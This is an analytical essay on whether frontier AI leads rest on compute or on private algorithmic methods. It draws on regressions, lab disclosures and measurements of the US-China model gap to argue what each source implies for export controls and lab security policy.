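# Secrets or scale: what the source of frontier AI leads means for governance

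## What does it mean for an AI lead to rest on secrets or on scale?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given date. A few companies, most of them American, build such models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers that trail them include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Analysts usually express the gap as a lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

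Governments try to shape that lead, mostly through computing power, or compute. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or people, and the United States applies them to advanced AI chips bound for China. Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Both tools suit a lead that comes from having more chips. If the leaders are ahead because their staff know things that others don't, chip controls leave the main advantage untouched, and the knowledge is what needs guarding. Most leads probably rest on both. Comparing the two requires a common unit and some understanding of how a frontier model is made.

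### How a frontier model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of words and adjusts the weights a little each time the prediction is wrong. The error that remains is the pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things this stage teaches. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much reinforcement learning can add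 by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak and the engineers get 30% of that in practice. Then 10,000 chips finish the job in about 23 days. At 15% they need 46 days, so training time depends on the engineers' skill as well as on the hardware.

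The training run that produces the released model is the last step of a much longer search. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that AI models write), basic research and other development work. Developers spend this much on trials because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The interview in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a similar filter, in which experiments that survive testing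 go to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

### Chips, methods and weights

Talk of "the AI lead" often runs together four things that behave quite differently once someone tries to protect them.

Chips are physical, and unlike anything else on the list, a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits regulation because large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse buyers, regulators can count operations, and very few firms control key steps of chip production.

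Shared methods are techniques that every serious developer can use because they are published or widely known. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Shared methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. They raise it for everyone, so they speed up the whole field without putting anyone ahead.

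Algorithmic secrets are private methods that make a developer more efficient and that its rivals lack. Some are algorithms in the narrow sense, but many are probably data recipes, such as which text to filter out, in what proportions to mix the rest, and which synthetic problems to add. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. As a sign of how much is spent on data, Millidge cites the labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI, which each take in around $1 billion, mostly, as far as Millidge can tell, from the big laboratories. Other secrets are tacit skills, such as keeping ever faster chips busy in ever larger clusters, which nobody has written down and which spread when staff change employers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the usual statistics miss this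 work, because a company that holds its chip utilisation steady while its clusters grow seems to have bought more compute without making any algorithmic progress.

Private knowledge can also become shared when others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives both cases and suggests that just knowing something is possible helps others do it.

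A model's weights are the product of all the chips and methods used to train it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without having trained it, which is why open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, spread so easily. But having the weights doesn't provide the cluster or the working knowledge needed to build the next model.

### Effective compute and the lead formula

A simple formula puts chips and methods on one scale:

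**Effective compute = training compute × shared efficiency × private efficiency**

A developer that trains with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that halve the compute needed for any given result, has the same effective compute as a developer that trains with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and lacks those methods. Epoch AI defines effective compute the same way but doesn't split efficiency in two. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes a similar split. It fits the benchmark scores of 809 language models to training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. The results can be used to convert a difference in scores into a multiplier on compute. In the regression, ten times more compute raises a model's (log-odds) score by 0.789, and a release in the latest period instead of the earliest raises it by 0.692.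 Shared progress over those two years or so therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or roughly 7.5.

The lead follows from a short derivation. Let g be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. In t years it grows by g^t. The leader was at the follower's present level however long ago it takes for g^t to equal the ratio between the two. Shared efficiency is the same on both sides and cancels out. Taking logarithms leaves:

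**Lead in years = [ln(compute ratio) + ln(private efficiency ratio)] / ln(g)**

Strictly, the formula gives how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's best. The two are equal if the follower's effective compute also grows by g a year. If it grows more slowly, the follower will need longer than the formula gives.

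In an example with invented numbers, the leader trains with 4 times the follower's compute, its private methods are worth another factor of 2, and g is 12.

- The ratio of effective compute is 4 × 2 = 8, and ln(8) / ln(12) is 0.84 years. The lead is about 10 months.
- If every secret leaks, the private ratio falls to 1. ln(4) / ln(12) is 0.56 years, so about 6.7 months remain.
- If the follower instead gets as much compute as the leader and learns nothing, about 3.3 months remain.

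If a thief takes only the weights, the gap drops to zero on the day of the theft, because both sides now hold the same model. But the theft doesn't change the ratios behind the gap. As the leader trains new models, the gap opens again, and after ten months it is back at ten months, unless the thief has learned something from the weights or used them to improve its own training.

g is 12 if training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, but both rates are open to argument. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. For efficiency, Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Fivefold and tenfold growth together make g equal to 50, and the same eightfold advantage then amounts to a lead of 6.4 months instead of 10. The makeup of the lead is less uncertain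 than its length, because changing g scales both terms equally. In this example, chips account for two thirds of the lead whatever g is.

### The chips-or-recipe test

The formula suggests asking, for any lead, whether the follower would gain more from the leader's chips or from its recipe, meaning all its private methods, including tacit skill. In theory, the larger ratio gives the answer. In the example, the follower would gain more from the chips, which would close 6.7 months of the gap, compared with 3.3 for the recipe.

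A recipe may help a follower by more than its efficiency ratio, because it also spares the follower much of the search. If a developer puts a tenth of its research compute into final training runs, and the leader's notes let it skip enough experiments to raise that share to three tenths, it has tripled the compute for those runs without buying more chips. It is unclear whether followers save this much. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits that expectation, but Z.ai's, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

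Chips have a similar hidden value, because developers use them to run the experiments that lead to new recipes. A developer with a large compute advantage this year is likely to have more secrets next year. The test measures each asset's value on the day of transfer and leaves out this later growth.

### Where the formula is weak

Many methods are worth more to a developer with more compute, which multiplying the factors together ignores. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives the made-up example of a network design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A follower limited to the smaller run would gain only a tenth from stealing the design, while the leader gains fourfold. Chips would also be worth less without the design, so the two together are worth more than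 the sum of what the test gives for each alone.

The evidence that this happens is fairly good for pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By switching off individual innovations and surveying the literature for the rest, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the remainder came from methods whose benefit rises with compute. In their experiments, the Transformer beat the older LSTM design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10^16. Frontier runs are many orders of magnitude larger than those tests, so the frontier figures depend on a long extrapolation. Nobody has comparable measurements for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*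 describes the same pattern as likely there but calls the evidence inconclusive.

Some methods do work at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without several known techniques, and found that the ones they had classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. A follower short of chips would want to know whether the secret it is getting depends on compute. Even if it doesn't, its gains may not multiply with those of other methods. Forethought notes that in the Gundlach experiments, a set of changes whose gains should have multiplied to 3.5 times yielded only 1.3 times.

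Private efficiency also varies more within a company than the formula implies. Mertens and colleagues found that one firm can train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than fortyfold. Anyone who compares just one model from each company can therefore easily mistake a good or bad training run for the effect of a secret. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes efficiency harder to measure. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the follower looks efficient when its performance partly depends on the leader's compute.

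Finally, g is not constant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure that merges many benchmarks into one score per model, sped up earlier. The best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years covered by Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as in the two years before. Neither series measures g directly, but given both, it would be strange to assume that g is steady. If g doubled from 12 to 24, the eightfold advantage in the example would shrink from 10 months to under 8. This assumes the ratio stays at eight, but a leader that accelerates alone will widen it.

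### Which policy each source favours

| Source of the lead | What the follower lacks | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compute for training and for experiments | Export controls on chips; compute thresholds to pick out the developers that matter |
| Shared methods | Nothing, so there is no lead to protect | Regular revision of compute thresholds as efficiency rises |
| Private methods | Algorithms, data recipes and tacit skill | Laboratory security for know-how; rules on personnel and on what they may share |
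| Model weights | The finished model | Security against theft of the weights; control over who may receive them |

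## What does the evidence say about where leads come from?

The lead formula requires a compute ratio and a private efficiency ratio, but the companies that could supply both numbers rarely publish either. Outsiders have to infer them from benchmark scores and estimates of training runs. The most thorough attempt, which Mertens and colleagues published in February 2026, attributes most of the performance of frontier models to compute. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithms had driven most of the recent growth. These two claims partly conflict, but less than they seem to.

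### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mainly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that a step from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%.

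Across the whole sample, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the developer for 14%. Another 47% is variation among models that one developer released in the same period, after accounting for compute, and it reflects factors such as fine-tuning, specialisation and luck. The fortyfold spread within companies compares models at the 90th percentile of this variation with models at the 10th. A company with a reliable secret method would presumably get more even results. Differences between developers are of a similar size. The estimated advantage over small developers ranges from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft.

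The study's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, applies only to the top models. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of the first result and 88% of the second. Estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. The table breaks down the improvement, first with all the models and then without those whose compute Mertens and colleagues had only from outside estimates.

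| Contribution to the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B | To GPT-4.5 | To DeepSeek-V3 (outside estimates dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The total improvement up to GPT-4.5 is 2.5, which is less than the contribution from compute alone. GPT-4.5's own term is negative because the model did worse than its compute would predict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

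These contributions depend on how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. The study uses 0.789, estimated from the full sample, in which all but 122 models belong to smaller developers. The same regression on the major developers' 61 largest models gives only 0.467 for compute and a larger effect for shared progress, 0.799. On those numbers, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two thirds, and the shared progress of the period would be worth some 50 times more compute instead of 7.5. Sixty-one models is a small sample, but they are the ones that most resemble the frontier, and their results allow for a considerably larger role for algorithms than the headline figure does.

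### What depends on the compute estimates

For 16 large proprietary models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates of model size and training data. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if GPT-4.5 took only a tenth as much, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 in the headline result.

The estimates of private methods are far more fragile. The regression has a separate term for each developer, so if the compute figures for all of one company's models were ten times too high, that term would absorb the entire error and nothing else would change. The company would look ten times less efficient than it is. Anthropic's estimated advantage over small developers is about ninefold, so if its compute were overestimated tenfold, its true advantage would be nearly ninetyfold. Even without such an error, the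 standard errors for Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose leads matter most, are almost as large as the estimates themselves. The study therefore can't show whether their private methods help a great deal or not at all.

Dropping the 16 models was meant to show that the main result survives without the outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, and compute still makes the largest contribution. But the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, looks wrong too. The usual rule of thumb gives that figure when applied to all 671 billion of the model's weights and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less. If the regression's slope stays the same, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.5, below the 0.7 from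 shared progress. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, so 0.5 is a rough figure, but the check no longer supports the claim that scale dominates.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan published a post on how to measure frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in the past few years, making total training compute a much worse guide to what a model can do than its pretraining loss. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, and some of these had advanced the frontier.

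Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. But in the same post, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

*backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports that the 10^26 FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning. However, the figure covers only "most" models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that this wording leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and works through a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. So the disclosure establishes that a run below 10^26 FLOP can advance the frontier, but Anthropic's best model may still have needed a larger one.

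Anthropic's published scores support Kaplan's account. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports. The ten-point gain therefore came after pretraining. Some of it may have come from more compute rather than better methods, since reinforcement learning uses compute too.

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of their regression because their data don't include the compute such models use while answering. In the same data as above, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 score 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's scale. GPT-4.5, the model that mostly supports the case for scale, scores 137 despite having a better pretraining loss. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less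 on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The omission matters because Epoch AI finds that the speed-up in the ECI since April 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

### Growth over time and gaps at one date

Suppose two companies use the same published methods, which become six times more efficient every year, and both double their training compute every year. Algorithms then account for 72% of each company's growth in effective compute (ln 6 as a share of ln 12). But if one company has four times as much compute as the other throughout, compute accounts for the entire gap between them. Algorithms can therefore drive most of the improvement in models without explaining any of one company's lead over another.

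Conversely, two companies with identical clusters could owe most of their progress to new chips, even if a secret method accounts for the entire gap between them.

Kaplan's statement is about growth, while the regression's slope comes mainly from comparing models of the same period and so is better evidence about gaps between models. Both can be true to that extent. But Mertens and colleagues also apply the slope to growth, which is the weaker part of their study. They attribute the whole rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 to compute, and this contradicts Kaplan. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since their sample ends 20 months before Kaplan's post. The rest probably comes from the sample's lack of reasoning models and from doubtful compute figures.

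Kaplan's claim doesn't separate Anthropic's private methods from shared progress, which gives nobody a lead. A comparison with OpenAI suggests that private methods don't put either company far ahead of the other. On Anthropic's scale, its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. That 3-point difference is smaller than the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, although 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in public ones.

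The low compute figures are better evidence of an advantage over laboratories outside the leading group. If Anthropic reached its scores with less compute than outsiders assumed, its methods must be better than they assumed. The leading laboratories may all use some of those methods while followers don't know them. To a government that wants to protect a national lead, such methods matter as much as one laboratory's secrets, even though they give no leader an edge over the others.

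### How fast efficiency rises

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models, the method behind the ECI. It assumes that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the effect of additional compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family, where the training recipe is the same, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

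The estimates are very uncertain. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models each. Depending on the family, the central estimate is a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. For comparison, the shared progress in the main regression of Mertens and colleagues works out to roughly threefold a year. The difference between six and three can't be attributed to private methods, because the benchmarks differ and the error bars are much too wide.

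Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half. The plausible range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5, or from under a fifth of the growth to nearly all of it. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an informal guess of perhaps 60% or 80%. Kaplan's word "dominated" fits the upper part of the plausible range, and Kaplan has seen internal data that none of the outside estimates include.

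Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly others can catch up. This method tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, and how fast that minimum falls. For models released from 2023 to 2025, it fell about 16-fold a year by the median across score levels, and nearly 60-fold by a weighted mean. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute.

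Critics have good reasons to distrust these figures. The rates for individual score levels range from 2 to almost 30,000. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 lowers the mean only to 44 and leaves the median at 16, which weakens the objection that wasteful early models like Grok 3 set the starting point too high. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may train newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer, which the training count misses. Distillation also inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress, but any estimate of how fast a follower can move should include it.

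How much protection a compute lead gives depends heavily on which rate is used. If required compute falls threefold a year, a follower whose training runs stay at a tenth of the size of the leader's needs about 25 months to match what the leader has today. At sixfold it needs 15 months, at 16-fold 10 months, and at 60-fold less than 7.

### Compute also buys methods

A shortage of chips holds a follower back less if finding new methods takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original publication used. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers who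 introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight older chips.

A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, because they compute the same result more efficiently and so don't need a full training run to prove they work. Some of these did need a large cluster for testing. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that this probably holds for countries under chip export controls too. DeepSeek offers some support, since 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, although developers tend to cite their own work.

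The catalogue draws only on open models and published papers, so it contains shared methods and no current secrets, which limits what it can show about leads. It also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that an idea works in a large model. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett accepts that limits at that level might slow progress. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a follower with few chips can have valuable ideas, but weaker evidence that it can tell which of them will work in a frontier model.

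A discovery that takes little compute also does not always help developers who are short of chips. Sanderson and colleagues found useful gains in small models, but many other methods help mainly in large ones. When a developer adopts such a method and trains a much larger model at the same time, any division of the credit between the method and the added compute is arbitrary. Both statistical studies avoid this problem by assuming that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues did test whether additional compute had become more valuable over time. They estimated that it had, by about a quarter, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

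Research spending also makes it harder to separate secrets from scale. Based on figures that Denain and Wu collected, OpenAI spent roughly 15 times as much on final training runs as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. On all other research compute, it spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. These ratios compare dollars spent over slightly different periods, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, OpenAI's advantage over both companies was larger in the search for methods than in final training runs.

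A regression that counts only the compute used in the final training run can't detect the advantage of running more experiments. If extra experiments lead a company to a better data recipe, the regression classes the gain as one of the developer's secrets, even though finding it took compute. This is how Kaplan can describe progress as mostly algorithmic and still rank compute above every other resource.

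Separating the effects of secrets and scale would take data on research compute from many developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start by reporting compute allocation, among other things. With similar figures from its rivals, one could check whether companies with the same amount of research compute still differ in efficiency. Such a difference would be much better evidence of secrets than anything now available.

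## How far behind are Chinese models, and what does the gap reveal about its source?

Until more companies publish figures on their research compute, the gap between US and Chinese models is some of the best evidence of what causes it. A chip shortage, secret methods and copying should each make the gap grow or shrink at different times. But measurements of the gap range from about two to 14 months, and much of that variation comes from differences in how it is measured.

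### The main measurements

Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and never fell below four months. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best US model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equal.

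Most other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are not released. These comparisons are relevant to China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when the first closed model with an equal or better score became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released.

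Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined 16 benchmarks from five fields into one capability score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open models with earlier closed models that perform about as well, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) does the same for Moonshot AI's newest model.

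| Who measured | What they compared | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US model, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
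| AISI | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | December 2026 | About 5 months |

### Why the figures disagree

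Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, trails the best US models vary widely with the method. DeepSeek's own published results put the gap at about two months, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a running tally based on Artificial Analysis' main index, puts it at 2.2 months. AISI's short hacking tasks give five months, and CAISI's test suite gives eight. On AISI's simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, V4 Pro did worse than a US model that was seven months older and had never led the field in hacking.

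The choice of tests explains much of this. DeepSeek picked which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but scores that high leave little room for a gap. On two tests with non-public questions, V4 Pro scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another language.

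CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but others find the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them harder to public benchmarks. The gap also depends on the kind of task. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has an ECI score two points above that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, yet CAISI found Kimi weaker on hacking and software tasks that take many steps.

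Its successor Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot announced in July 2026, repeated the pattern. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how K3 did on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. Hacking may be a poor guide to Moonshot's general level, though. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the next model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

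Gaps in points or percentages are hard to translate into time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models in September at three points on one index and five on another. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the leader's score is 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answers 56% of the time. The gap looks small, but we can't tell from it how long the follower needs to gain 40 points.

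Even with a known growth rate, converting a gap in ECI points into months depends on the method. The best US score on the ECI rose 12 points in the year to April 2026, so at that rate Epoch AI's eight-point gap would be about eight months. Epoch AI's headline figure is four months because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled estimates. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap was six months.

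Release-day figures understate the usual gap, because it grows by a day every day until the next good model appears. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot published them on 27 July, as planned, and no other open model beat K3 on the index in the meantime, the gap had grown to 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out and cut it to 64. K3.1 Pro was available to anyone through Moonshot's own service from 24 October, and counting from that date puts it 53 days behind. Epoch AI's daily averages avoid the bias in release-day figures.

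US companies also hold back some of their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Measuring from the April release instead of the June one would add about two months to the lag of any Chinese model that matched Fable 5. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they compete by giving weights away.

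Open-weight models haven't always been a good stand-in for Chinese ones. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model, only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Two months earlier, the US–China gap had been 14 months. This helps explain why Epoch AI reports a gap of three months for open models and seven for Chinese ones over nearly the same period.

Allowing for all this, Chinese models in the second half of 2026 were probably two to four months behind released US models on popular public benchmarks, and four to eight months behind on unfamiliar or long tasks.

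### How the gap has changed

The gap narrowed most clearly at the start of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Less than four weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which Raschka puts 130 days behind. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024.

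After that, the series show different trends. Epoch AI's gap for open models has grown slightly. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and thinks the gap has broadly held since then. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, which would mean open models are catching up. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025.

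The measured gap depends partly on which tests people use. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares the models of each era on benchmarks that mattered at the time, because old tests stop separating models once they all do well, and older models fail new tests. The safest reading is that the gap narrowed sharply when reasoning models arrived and has since changed by no more than a few months.

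### What a compute shortage would predict

If chips alone held Chinese developers back, the gap would widen whenever US training runs grew faster than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese runs grew little for about a year, from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), up from 133 for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max may have used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it scored no better than rivals trained with less compute.

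If US training compute had grown fivefold a year over the same period and efficiency sixfold for everyone, the lead formula implies that the gap would have widened by nearly four months a year. No series shows it widening at close to that rate. Either Chinese developers became more efficient faster than their rivals, or US runs grew more slowly than the general trend. The second is quite possible, because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only about three times its estimate for GPT-4, released more than two years earlier.

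Other evidence fits the compute explanation better. No Chinese model had taken the overall lead by the end of 2025, and K3.1 Pro has not done so on Raschka's index. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had substantially more reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro therefore came from Moonshot finding more computing power, although Moonshot also reworked its training software to use the extra compute effectively.

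### What private methods would predict

A lead that rests on secrets should show up when developers on both sides use the same amount of compute. One pair of models comes close to that test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B within two weeks of each other. Epoch AI estimates that the American model took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Chinese one 4.8 × 10^24. The Chinese model scored about five points higher, so OpenAI's ordinary methods gave it no visible advantage. OpenAI could still have secrets, because it had good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone can take apart.

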